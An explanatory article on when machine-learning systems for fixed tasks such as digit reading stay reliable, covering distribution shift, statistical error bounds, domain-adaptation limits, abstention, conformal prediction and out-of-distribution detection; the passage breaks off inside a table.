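# Automating known, fixed tasks with machine learning: when it is reliable and when it fails

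## Fixed tasks, training data and the ways inputs change

Supervised machine learning builds a program from examples instead of hand-written rules. Each example pairs an input with its correct answer, such as a chest X-ray with a diagnosis, a card payment with a label of fraud or not fraud, or an image of a handwritten numeral with the digit its writer meant. The method suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily spell out, and it has long been used where mistakes cost money. American banks have used neural networks to read the amounts on cheques since 1996.

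A system of this kind can be highly accurate on inputs that resemble its examples and badly wrong on others, often with no outward sign of error. The cause is called distribution shift, which means any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians worked on parts of the problem long before neural networks became common. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, dates the study of one part to 1966 or earlier. Distribution shift became a named problem in AI safety in 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues included robustness to it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

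### From examples to a working system

Reading handwritten digits on forms is a useful example because the task is simple and researchers documented its early failures unusually well. The developers collect images of digits, record the right answer for each, and set some images aside for testing. A learning program runs a neural network on the rest many times, compares the network's outputs with the recorded digits, and adjusts the network's numerical parameters to reduce the error. The trained network gives each image ten scores, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. The developers then run it on the test images and count its mistakes. If it makes few enough, they freeze the parameters and install the system. Processing new images doesn't change the installed system, so the same image always produces the same answer.

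An error rate $e$ measured on $n$ held-out images is uncertain by about $2\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$, the usual margin given in *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019). An error rate of 1% on 10,000 images therefore means 1% give or take 0.2 percentage points. This margin accounts only for chance in which images were sampled, and it assumes that future images come from the training distribution, the population that supplied the examples.

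In 1992 the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ended up testing that assumption. They sent research groups a training set of characters written by 2,100 Census field workers, then a test set written by 500 high school students. Most participants said the test characters looked different and harder. NIST then ran a check, which Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) describe in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*. A simple classifier trained on digits from 450 Census workers misread 1.7% of other Census workers' digits and 6.8% of the students'. The same method trained on students' digits misread 3.8% of other students' digits. So roughly 2 points of the 5.1-point rise reflect harder handwriting, and roughly 3 reflect training on a different group of writers.

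That division is rough because the two sets of forms differed in more than their writers. NIST had used different software to cut each set into single characters, and the program for the Census forms failed on far more characters, perhaps losing the hardest ones. Still, the trouble could be very specific. One entrant, Kodak, lowered its test error from 4.7% to 4.1% just by adding sevens with a crossbar to its training data.

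The creators of MNIST, which became the standard digit benchmark, deliberately removed this shift by having students and Census workers each supply half of the training images and half of the test images. Accuracy on MNIST has since reached 99.87%, but that figure applies to training and test digits drawn from the same two groups of writers. It also doesn't carry over to other sets of digits. In *From isolated handwritten characters to fields recognition*, Kermorvant, Bianne and colleagues (2009) took three methods with MNIST error between 0.9% and 1.4% and retrained them on 60,000 digits from badly scanned Italian tax forms. Error on held-out digits from those forms was 2.3%, 9.7% and 11.6%, and the method that had done best on MNIST did worst. Because the methods were retrained, these results don't measure the effect of shift, but they do mean that a benchmark score is a poor guide to which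 system to buy. Wilkinson and colleagues' only recommendation was that buyers test any system on their own data in a realistic setting.

### Known tasks and fixed tasks

A task is known if someone can state its inputs, its correct answers and the consequences of getting them wrong. Digit reading meets this definition less easily than it seems to, because the correct answer is not always clear. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that people cannot recognise a noticeable fraction of the digits in an older postal data set. In the NIST exercise, a person who classified 10,000 of the students' digits at about two per second got 1.57% wrong.

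The error rate on single digits does not show how often a system will misread a whole number, where the errors will fall or how much they will matter. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, assembled five-digit US ZIP codes from digits by a single writer, because one wrong digit can send a letter to the wrong place. The best network misread 0.83% of single MNIST digits but 3.0% of ZIP codes. About half of the wrong codes do not exist, so a look-up table would catch them, but the other half are real codes for other places. The error rate also varied by region, from zero in the part of Vermont with codes beginning 05 to 8% in the Los Angeles area. On a cheque, the position of the digit matters too, since an error in the cents is trivial compared with one in the thousands of dollars.

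A task is fixed if the data and the rule linking inputs to answers stay the same as in training. This depends on the future, so no test before installation can establish it. Being known and being fixed are separate conditions. Spam filtering is fairly well known, since users can say which messages they did not want, but it is not fixed, because senders change their wording to get past the filter. Grading essays for elegance might stay fixed for decades without being known, if no two examiners agree on the grades.

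### Counting the mistakes

Overall error hides the kind of mistake, so evaluators usually split the counts. Take a single yes-or-no question, whether an image shows a zero, and an invented test of 10,000 images:

| | Image is a zero | Image is another digit |
|---|---|---|
| System reports a zero | 950 | 90 |
| System reports another digit | 50 | 8,910 |

Sensitivity is the share of real zeros that the system reports as zeros (950 of 1,000, or 95%). Specificity is the share of other digits that it does not report as zeros (8,910 of 9,000, or 99%). Positive predictive value is the share of its reported zeros that are real (950 of 1,040, or 91%). The people who act on the output care most about positive predictive value, which depends on how common zeros are.

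The system gives each digit a score and reports a zero when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more zeros but also produces more false ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate positive cases from negative ones, without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three zeros score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two other digits score 0.5 and 0.1, the zero scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

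A threshold can also decide when the system should give no answer and pass the case to a person, which is called abstention. Wilkinson and colleagues defined the error rate accordingly, as the share of wrong answers among those that the system does not reject. An early postal network by LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, had 1% error with about 9% of digits rejected. On the Italian forms, the system of Kermorvant and colleagues got 14.6% of 16-character tax codes wrong when it had to read them all and was told where on the form to look. When it could leave 35% unread, the error on the remainder fell to 0.01%. (Even if the test had used all 36,337 forms in the collection, that would be two or three mistakes, so the figure is imprecise.)

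The right threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with having a person do the task. If a misrouted letter costs one dollar and a clerk's reading costs five cents, the system should answer only when its chance of error is below 5%. The developers use their test images to work out which scores correspond to a 5% chance of error, and the same scores may correspond to a different chance of error on other images.

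### Four changes to a digit reader

The joint distribution of the image $x$ and the correct answer $y$ can be factored in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Suppose the office buys a new scanner that produces fainter strokes. The images change but the correct label for each digit does not, so $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. This is called covariate shift. The network may still make more errors, because it learned only an approximation of the rule linking images to digits, and it learned that from dark strokes. Test figures may not reflect these errors. If faintness lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of the images and the AUROC stay the same, but the system misses more zeros at the old threshold.

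Label shift occurs when the frequency of each digit, $P(y)$, changes but its appearance, $P(x \mid y)$, does not. For example, the form might go to a population that writes more zeros because many respondents have no income to report. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but positive predictive value changes. In the invented test above, if 3,000 of the 10,000 images were zeros, the system would report 2,850 real zeros and 70 false ones, and its positive predictive value would rise from 91% to 98%. If only 100 were zeros, it would report 95 real zeros and 99 false ones, so about half of its reported zeros would be wrong. The best answer for an ambiguous image can also change. If people writing a zero and people writing a six are equally likely to produce a particular loop, that loop is equally likely to be either digit when the two are equally common, but has a three in four chance of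 being a zero when zeros are three times as common as sixes.

Real changes in inputs tend to combine more than one kind of shift. Wagstaff's ZIP codes have a label shift relative to MNIST, with more 0s, 3s, 4s and 5s and fewer 8s and 9s. They also have a covariate shift, because students, whose digits are harder to classify, wrote half of MNIST's test digits but make up only about 14% of the writers behind the ZIP codes. If each digit had an independent 0.83% chance of error, about 4.1% of codes would be wrong, but Wagstaff observed 3.0%. Wagstaff attributes gaps like this one to differences in how common and how difficult the digits are.

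Concept shift is a change in the rule that relates inputs to answers, $P(y \mid x)$. For example, a housing form might use 1 for owner and 2 for tenant, and a new edition might swap the codes. A system trained on the old form would still read the numerals correctly, but it would record every owner as a tenant and every tenant as an owner. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

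The last case is a letter in a box meant for digits. A network with ten outputs, one for each digit, has no output for "none of these", so it will probably classify an S as a 5. Kermorvant and colleagues expected so many of these confusions that they merged 0 with O, 1 with I, 2 with Z, 5 with S and 8 with B, and relied on later checks to separate them. An input from outside the training distribution, such as a kind of object that never appeared in the training data, is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

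Concept shift is usually measured by how much the old rule and the new rule disagree, averaged over inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that this average can take any value when the new inputs fall where the training data had none. For example, a rule learned from letters that didn't include Q has no answer for a Q, so there is nothing to compare. They instead pair each new input mostly with training inputs close to it and compare the answers across each pair. This requires first collecting correct answers from both settings.

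### What the inputs reveal on their own

Once a system is running, an office usually lacks correct answers to check it against, because producing them was the work it wanted to save. Some changes in the inputs can be detected without correct answers. For example, fainter scans lower the average darkness of the images, and a Q may look unlike anything in the training set.

Label shift changes how often a system reports each label, and *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to measure the shift from those reports. If sensitivity and specificity stay at the values in the table and a share $p$ of the images are zeros, the system will report zeros at a rate of $r = 0.95p + 0.01(1-p)$, so $p = (r - 0.01)/0.94$. An office that sees the rate of reported zeros climb to 29.2% can infer that 30% of the images are zeros, without checking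 any of them. The method works even with an inaccurate classifier, provided that its error rates for each digit are known and distinct enough for the equations to have a single solution.

The formula relies on each digit looking as it did before. If the new scanner closes the loops of some sixes so that they resemble zeros, the rate of reported zeros also rises, and the formula gives a wrong answer with no warning that it is wrong. More unlabelled images would not help. Tasche points out that when the new images stay within the range of the old, label shift and covariate shift can produce exactly the same unlabelled images, so nobody can tell from the images alone which has occurred. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as a record that the office replaced its scanner.

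Concept shift can be impossible to detect from the images alone. If half of households own their homes and half rent, swapping the two codes leaves the mix of images unchanged. If 65% own, the swap cuts the share of 1s from 65% to 35%, and anyone who assumes label shift will wrongly conclude that home ownership has fallen sharply. A letter O can also go undetected, because it can have exactly the same shape as a zero, so no unfamiliarity score will pick it out.

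Some tasks have rules that can expose a wrong output without labels. A predicted ZIP code may not exist, and the last character of an Italian tax code has to agree with the other fifteen. Kermorvant and colleagues found that using the tax code rule cut the error rate on whole codes from 31.4% to 14.6%. If outputs start to fail such checks more often, that is evidence that errors are rising, whatever the cause. These checks would not help with the housing form, where 1 and 2 are both valid entries before and after the swap.

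### Stating the conditions in advance

Since engineers can tell so little from inputs alone, they also write down the conditions in which a system may run. In work on driverless cars, this description is called the operational design domain, and it covers the places, weather, roads and equipment for which the designers built the system. For a digit reader, it might list the edition of the form, the scanner models and their resolution, and the country where respondents learned to write. Staff can check these conditions without knowing the correct answers. If a new scanner model or edition of the form takes the system outside its domain, staff switch to a fallback, perhaps having clerks type in the numbers until someone has tested the system again.

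Such a list can miss conditions that matter, because it contains only those its writers thought of. In 1992, "American adults and teenagers filling in a Census Bureau form" would have been a sensible domain. It covers both the field workers and the students, yet the error of NIST's classifier was four times as high on the students' writing as on the field workers'.

### Automation and intelligence

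François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, gives a widely quoted account of why such systems fail on new inputs. In *Deep Learning with Python* he distinguishes automation from intelligence. An automated system is static. It does specific things in a specific context and fails when a situation does not match its programming, whether that programming came from a person or from training data. An intelligent agent adapts as it encounters situations that nobody prepared it for. Chollet classes trained networks as automated systems, though they do better than a list of if-then rules. They are capable of what he calls local generalization, which means they cope with variation that their developers anticipated and covered amply in the examples, such as new camera angles in pet photographs. Beyond that variation, their answers quickly stop making sense. For example, a network trained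 on ordinary photographs labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

Chollet adds that a fixed task doesn't require intelligence, because engineers can reach any level of skill they want by adding data or rules. He means this as a criticism of the direction of AI research, but it is good news for an office with forms to process, as long as the task stays the same.

This is one view, and parts of it are out of date. The book's passages on what large language models cannot do predate the results of 2026 and are no guide to current systems. The book reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored between 76% and 88% in December 2024 on Chollet's test of unfamiliar puzzles, and he credits methods that let a system adapt while it works on a problem. Experiments are needed to determine whether broad training or such adaptation frees a system from distribution shift. A digit reader with frozen parameters is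 still static in Chollet's sense.

Defining "local" is harder. If it means only "wherever the system still works", the claim is true by definition and useless for prediction. Predicting a failure requires a measure of distance from the training data that does not depend on the system's errors. Human judgement is a poor substitute. Few people would think a seven with a bar through it is far from a seven without one, but a system trained only on plain sevens may misread it.

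## What statistical theory guarantees and where the guarantees end

Statisticians can guarantee an upper limit on a system's future error rate from a test alone, as long as future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Their proofs make no assumptions about how the system works internally, so they apply equally to the digit readers of 1989 and the largest current networks. Once the distribution changes, every guarantee depends on an extra assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones.

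### Guarantees for unchanged data

The usual margin of error, $2\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$, is an approximation, and it breaks down when a system makes very few mistakes. If the test turns up no errors at all, the formula gives a margin of zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, doesn't have this flaw. Let $e$ be the true error rate and $\hat e$ the share of wrong answers on $n$ independent test cases. Then for any margin $t$,

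$$P(|\hat e - e| \ge t) \le 2\exp(-2nt^2).$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving gives $t = \sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 test cases, $t$ is 0.0136, so the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. Because the inequality covers every possible error rate, its margin is wider than necessary for a system that makes few errors. At 1% error, the approximate margin was only 0.2 points.

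A test without errors allows a tighter bound on the true error rate. If that rate is $b$, the chance of getting through $m$ cases without a mistake is $(1-b)^m$. This chance falls to 5% when $b$ is about $3/m$, so statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without an error, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would only put it below 2.2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the general form of this calculation, which allows for any number of errors, and point out that no tighter bound is possible from a test of a single classifier. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million, a buyer needs about three million cases without a mistake.

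All of this assumes that the test cases are independent draws from one distribution and that future cases come from that distribution too. Independence can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose 10,000 test digits come from only 100 writers, and the system reads either all of a writer's digits correctly or none of them. The test then has only 100 independent cases, so the Hoeffding margin is 13.6 points. Real handwriting falls between this case and full independence.

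The developers must also finish the system before they look at the test results. If they test 1,000 versions and keep the best one, they must allow for luck by replacing 5% with 0.005% in the calculation, which widens the margin only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. But the formula has no correction for a change in the distribution. A million more test digits from Census workers would not have shown NIST how badly its classifier would do on the students' digits.

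### A bound for changed data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does allow for change. It concerns a yes-or-no classifier $h$ chosen from a class $H$, such as all the networks that one design can produce. Writing $S$ for the old setting (the source) and $T$ for the new one (the target), the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

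The left-hand side is the error rate in the new setting, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate in the old setting, which an ordinary test measures.

The divergence $d(S,T)$ compares the old inputs with the new ones. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is half of $d$ and lies between 0 and 1. Calculating it doesn't require the correct answers, so engineers can estimate it from unlabelled data, usually by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the best such classifier does little better than guessing, the divergence is small. The divergence therefore measures distance from the training data without depending on the system's own errors, and Chollet's idea of local generalization lacked such a measure.

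The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve. It is zero if some classifier in $H$ works perfectly in both settings.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On new inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds the rate on old inputs by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$. On old inputs they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound, because the error rates of $h^*$ on old and new inputs sum to $\lambda$.

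Measuring $\lambda$ requires correct answers from the new setting, because $\lambda$ includes an error rate there. In the example of the housing form that swapped its codes, the divergence is zero if half of households own their homes, yet a classifier that was 99% right before the swap is 99% wrong after it. Every classifier's error rates on the two editions of the form add up to 100%, so $\lambda$ is 1. But the office can measure only the first two terms, which add up to 1%.

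The divergence can also be large when the system works well. Suppose two classifiers in $H$ agree on every dark scan and disagree on every faint one. After a switch from dark scans to faint ones, half the divergence is 1, so the bound allows any error rate, even if the installed system reads faint digits perfectly. A large divergence is therefore a reason to test the system, but it doesn't by itself show that the system is failing.

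Estimating the divergence from samples also adds a penalty, which grows with the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each setting, the penalty is about 68 percentage points, and modern networks have far larger VC dimensions. The bound is therefore useless for calculating a real network's error rate, but it does identify what someone would have to know to do so.

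### Two worlds with the same data

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can do without $\lambda$.

Suppose an office has old images labeled with correct yes-or-no answers and new, unlabeled images, none of which appears among the old ones. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the correct answers for new images, with each answer in one world the opposite of the answer in the other. The office has the same data in both worlds, so any method it uses will produce the same classifier in both. That classifier is right about each new image in exactly one of the two worlds, so its error rates on the new images sum to 100% across the worlds, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. If the method makes random choices, the same holds for its average error. More unlabeled images won't help, because they would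 also be the same in both worlds.

The same argument applies to only estimating how accurate an existing system is. If the system is 99% accurate in one world and 1% accurate in the other, any single estimate will be off by at least 49 percentage points in one of them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) concludes that every method of estimating accuracy without new answers relies on some assumption about the kind of shift, and may be useless under a different kind.

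Assuming covariate shift doesn't rule out either of the two worlds. If no input occurs in both settings, no input's correct answer can change between them, so the assumption holds automatically. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with numbers on a line. The old inputs are odd multiples of a tiny step and all have the answer 0, while the new inputs are the even multiples in between and may all have the answer 1. For classifiers that consist of a single cut-off point, the divergence is tiny because the two sets are interleaved, but $\lambda$ is close to 1. Images are similar in that a new scan almost never matches an old one pixel for pixel, because there are so many possible images.

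*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) acknowledges that real tasks are more regular than this, since correct answers don't flip between neighbouring inputs. If every assignment of answers to inputs were equally likely, nothing would be learnable, and no real problem is like that. But a milder version of the difficulty remains, because two smooth, simple rules can nearly coincide over the whole training range and separate outside it. If random noise in the data has size $\sigma$ and the rules differ by about $\varepsilon$ within the training range, no method can reliably choose between them from training data until the number of examples approaches $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. This limit also applies to cross-validation (repeatedly testing on held-out parts of the training data). For rules that differ by a thousandth of the noise, it means about a million examples.

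### Reweighting old cases

Under covariate shift, importance weighting can estimate the new error rate from old answers if the old and new inputs overlap enough. It weights each old case by how much more common its kind of input has become, $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$.

Suppose an old test set contains 9,000 dark scans, of which the system misreads 90, and 1,000 faint scans, of which it misreads 100. The overall error rate is 1.9%. The office then buys more faint scanners, so that half of its images will be faint. Each dark scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each faint scan a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted errors come to $90 \times 0.56 + 100 \times 5$, or about 550 in 10,000, so the office can estimate, without labelling any new images, that its error rate will be 5.5%.

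Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a minority of the cases now carries half the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which here gives 3,600 instead of 10,000. If the old test set had contained just one faint scan, that scan would have had a weight of 5,000, and the effective number of cases would have been four. With no faint scans at all, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and the method could not be used. This also explains why the two worlds don't contradict the method's success here. Ben-David and colleagues note that they could give every new input a tiny probability in the old data, so that the inputs overlap, without changing what their examples show. The weights would then be finite but enormous, and no sample of realistic size would contain the cases that mattered.

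Engineers can also train on reweighted data, which is riskier. In another pair of examples from the same work, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each available classifier answers 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Suppose the correct answer in the old data is 1 everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. The best cut-off is then 0.85, which is wrong only for the top 5% of inputs. If all the new inputs fall in that top 5%, reweighting moves the cut-off to 1, so the classifier answers 1 to everything. This cuts the error from 100% to zero if the correct answer there is still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if the correct answer has become 0. Engineers cannot distinguish the two cases using the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs, because these are identical in both.

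### Declining to answer

A system can also control its errors by declining some cases. When the office weighed the cost of a clerk's reading against the cost of a misrouted letter, it was following a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. If the best answer has probability $p$ of being right and an error costs $C$, answering has an expected cost of $C(1-p)$. Passing the case to a person costs $c$, so the system should answer when $1-p \le c/C$. If a reading costs five cents and an error costs one dollar, the system should answer when the chance of error is at most 5%. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) describes Chow's threshold as optimal in the Bayesian sense, which means that no other rule has a lower expected cost if the probabilities are correct.

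Correct probabilities are hard to get after a distribution shift. If the system estimates a 4% chance of error on some faint scans when the true chance is 20%, it will answer them itself at an expected cost of 20 cents each, four times what a clerk would charge.

It can also be hard to quantify the harm from an error or from declining to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a driverless car that hands control back to its driver. They instead let the user set a maximum error rate and try to answer as many cases as possible within it. Their procedure needs a trained network, a confidence score such as the network's highest output, and a fresh set of labelled cases. It sorts those cases by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle, counts the errors above it, and computes the exact upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is under the user's limit, the procedure tries a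 lower threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Because it tests about $\log_2 m$ thresholds on the same $m$ cases, it divides the permitted chance of failure by that number.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was 93.5% accurate when it had to classify every photograph. They used about 5,000 labelled photographs to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check the result, and allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the true error rate would exceed the chosen limit. With a 1% error limit, the system answered 79% of the check photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. It answered 85% with a 2% limit and 96% with a 5% limit.

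The confidence scores need to rank the cases reasonably well, but they don't have to be true probabilities. A poor ranking means the system answers fewer cases, but it doesn't break the guarantee. The guarantee requires the cases to be independent draws from one distribution, and it applies to the answered cases as a group. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that the ranking can deteriorate under covariate shift. The system may then answer hard cases and abstain on easy ones.

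Abstention can still provide a guarantee under almost any change in the inputs if the correct rule belongs to a known, simple class and stays the same. Suppose a benefits office approves claims below a fixed amount and refuses those above it, and its records show approvals up to $400 and refusals from $600. Every cut-off between these amounts fits the records. A system that answers only where all of these cut-offs agree will never be wrong, however the mix of claims changes, but it will never answer if all the new claims are for $500. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) traces the general theory to a 2020 framework called PQ learning, and states that any guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about structure or accepting that the system won't answer every case.

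A related approach accepts or rejects the new data as a whole. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the algorithm receives labelled old cases and unlabelled new inputs. It may reject the new data only if it detects a shift, and if it accepts, it outputs a classifier with a guaranteed error limit. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficient versions of this approach to some neural networks. In both papers, the error limit still depends on $\lambda$. The algorithm would accept the housing form with the swapped codes because the images pass every test, and its guarantee would hold, but the error limit would be too high to be useful.

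### Conformal prediction

A system can give a list of possible answers to a hard case instead of declining it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets the length of the list so that it contains the right answer at a rate fixed in advance. The split version works with any trained system and requires little computation.

Say an office wants lists of digits that miss the correct digit at most 5% of the time, and it has 999 labelled images that were not used in training. It scores each image by how badly the network's output fits the correct digit, for example as 1 minus the probability the network gave that digit. It sorts the 999 scores and takes the 950th smallest as the cut-off, since $0.95 \times (999+1) = 950$. If the cut-off is 0.80, the system lists, for each new image, every digit with a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of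 at least 0.20. For a clear seven, it lists only 7. If the network gives a loop a probability of 0.55 for zero and 0.40 for six, it lists both digits.

The 95% guarantee follows from ranking the new image's score for its correct digit together with the other 999. If all 1,000 images come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The list contains the right digit exactly when the rank is 950 or lower, which has a probability of 95% (or slightly more if scores can tie). This holds even for a bad network, which meets the target by producing long lists. Researchers call this 95% "coverage", but those who write about abstention use the same word for the share of cases that a system answers.

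The 95% is an average over images. If 80% of images are easy and their lists contain the right digit 99% of the time, the method still meets the target when the lists for the other 20% contain it only 79% of the time. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) raises this problem for subgroups of patients. It also describes a proof that, without assumptions about the data, any method that guarantees the target rate for every individual input must produce intervals of infinite expected length when the answer is a number.

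The guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples the office could have collected. Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that for about half of all large calibration samples, the installed system misses more often than the target. With 999 images the shortfall is small, since actual coverage will usually be between 93.6% and 96.4%. An office that wants 95% confidence of reaching the target with its own sample can use the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th.

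Shift does much more damage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains this with two groups of inputs, one of which tends to have lower scores. If that group makes up a larger share of the calibration data than of the new data, the cut-off is too low. The system in the example above would keep producing the same kind of lists, but its coverage would fall from 95% to 89% if the share of hard images rose from 20% to 50%, and to 79% if every image were hard.

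In general, coverage falls by at most $\rho$ if no event's probability changes by more than $\rho$ between the old and new distributions. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for its own application. Here $\rho$ is 0.3, so the bound guarantees only 65% coverage, well below the actual 89%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound that can be tighter because it compares the scores instead of the raw data. Neither result helps an office that doesn't know $\rho$, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate this kind of distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

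Weighted conformal prediction restores the coverage guarantee under covariate shift. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) give each calibration score its importance weight and set the cut-off where the accumulated weight reaches 95% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new input, whose score the method treats as infinite. If inputs of that kind were very rare in the old data, the new input's weight may be more than 5% of the total. The cut-off is then infinite and the system lists every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless to the office.

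Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using five other measurements to predict the noise level. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits of the data:

| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Covariate shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Covariate shift, true weights | 90.8% |
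| Covariate shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converted its probabilities into ratios. The test was easy because there were only five input measurements and the researchers had created the shift with a formula that exactly suits logistic regression, one of their two methods. The other method, random forests, did equally well on average but sometimes gave much longer intervals. Good weights are much harder to estimate for photographs or scans. Weighting also can't correct for concept shift, because it relies on the old answers still being correct.

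Large weights also make the cut-off less certain. Pournaderi considers a group that makes up 0.05% of the old data and 1% of the new, which gives its members a weight of about 21. Under earlier bounds, which depend on the largest weight, the calibration set counts as 21 times smaller. Pournaderi proves that for a 5% miss rate, the uncertainty depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the highest weights. That average is 5.2 here, so the calibration set counts as about a fifth of its actual size. He also proves that some loss of precision is unavoidable however the cut-off is chosen, and that this loss grows with the variance of the weights.

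Without an assumption such as covariate shift, the problem of two indistinguishable worlds returns. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study the stricter goal of reaching the target rate for each class separately, such as for both sevens and zeros. They construct pairs of worlds in which all the old data and new inputs are identical, but one class needs a higher cut-off in the second world. A method without new labels must meet the target in both worlds, so its lists are longer than necessary in the first. A system can always meet the target by listing every digit, so the benefit of new labels is shorter lists.

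A task with few classes needs a manageable number of labels. By Han and colleagues' formula, an office that wants a 5% miss rate for each of ten digits, with 95% confidence in all ten at once, needs at least 117 newly labelled images of each digit before it can set any finite cut-off. Halving the tolerated error in the cut-offs takes about four times as many labels. Rare classes also take more work because examples are harder to find. If only 1% of incoming digits are eights, the office would have to check about 11,700 random images to find 117 of them.

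### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a method trained only on ordinary inputs can learn to flag foreign ones, such as letters in a box meant for digits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version, states the conditions in detail. Detection counts as learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the best detector in its class as training examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every situation considered.

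If those situations include every possible mix of ordinary and foreign inputs, detection is not learnable, because some foreign inputs look like ordinary ones, as a letter O looks like a zero. Whether to flag a loop that could be either depends on how often people write letters in the box. Training data containing only digits can't show how often that happens, so no method can find the best policy for every mix. Detection is also not learnable if the goal is a high AUROC instead of a low error rate, because the best ranking depends on which foreign inputs appear.

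Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the detectors have a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and can accept an unlimited number of inputs. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an input that falls in one could be an unusual five or not a digit at all.

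Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable when the set of possible inputs is finite and the class of detectors is rich enough. The set of digital images is technically finite, but this is of little practical help because there are about $10^{1888}$ possible grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels. A more useful case is when the number of possible training distributions is finite. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single detector can perform close to the best possible against every kind of foreign input that might accompany it. They argue that images with clearly different content and style from the training images can meet such conditions, and conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

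Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition to see how much of the bad news would remain. They allow the number of examples needed to depend on the unknown distribution, so that a method may keep collecting data until it has enough, with no limit fixed in advance. They also place no restriction on the class of detectors. A lack of overlap is still not sufficient, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, but several stronger conditions are:

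| Condition on ordinary and foreign inputs | Learnable? | Can the number of examples be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
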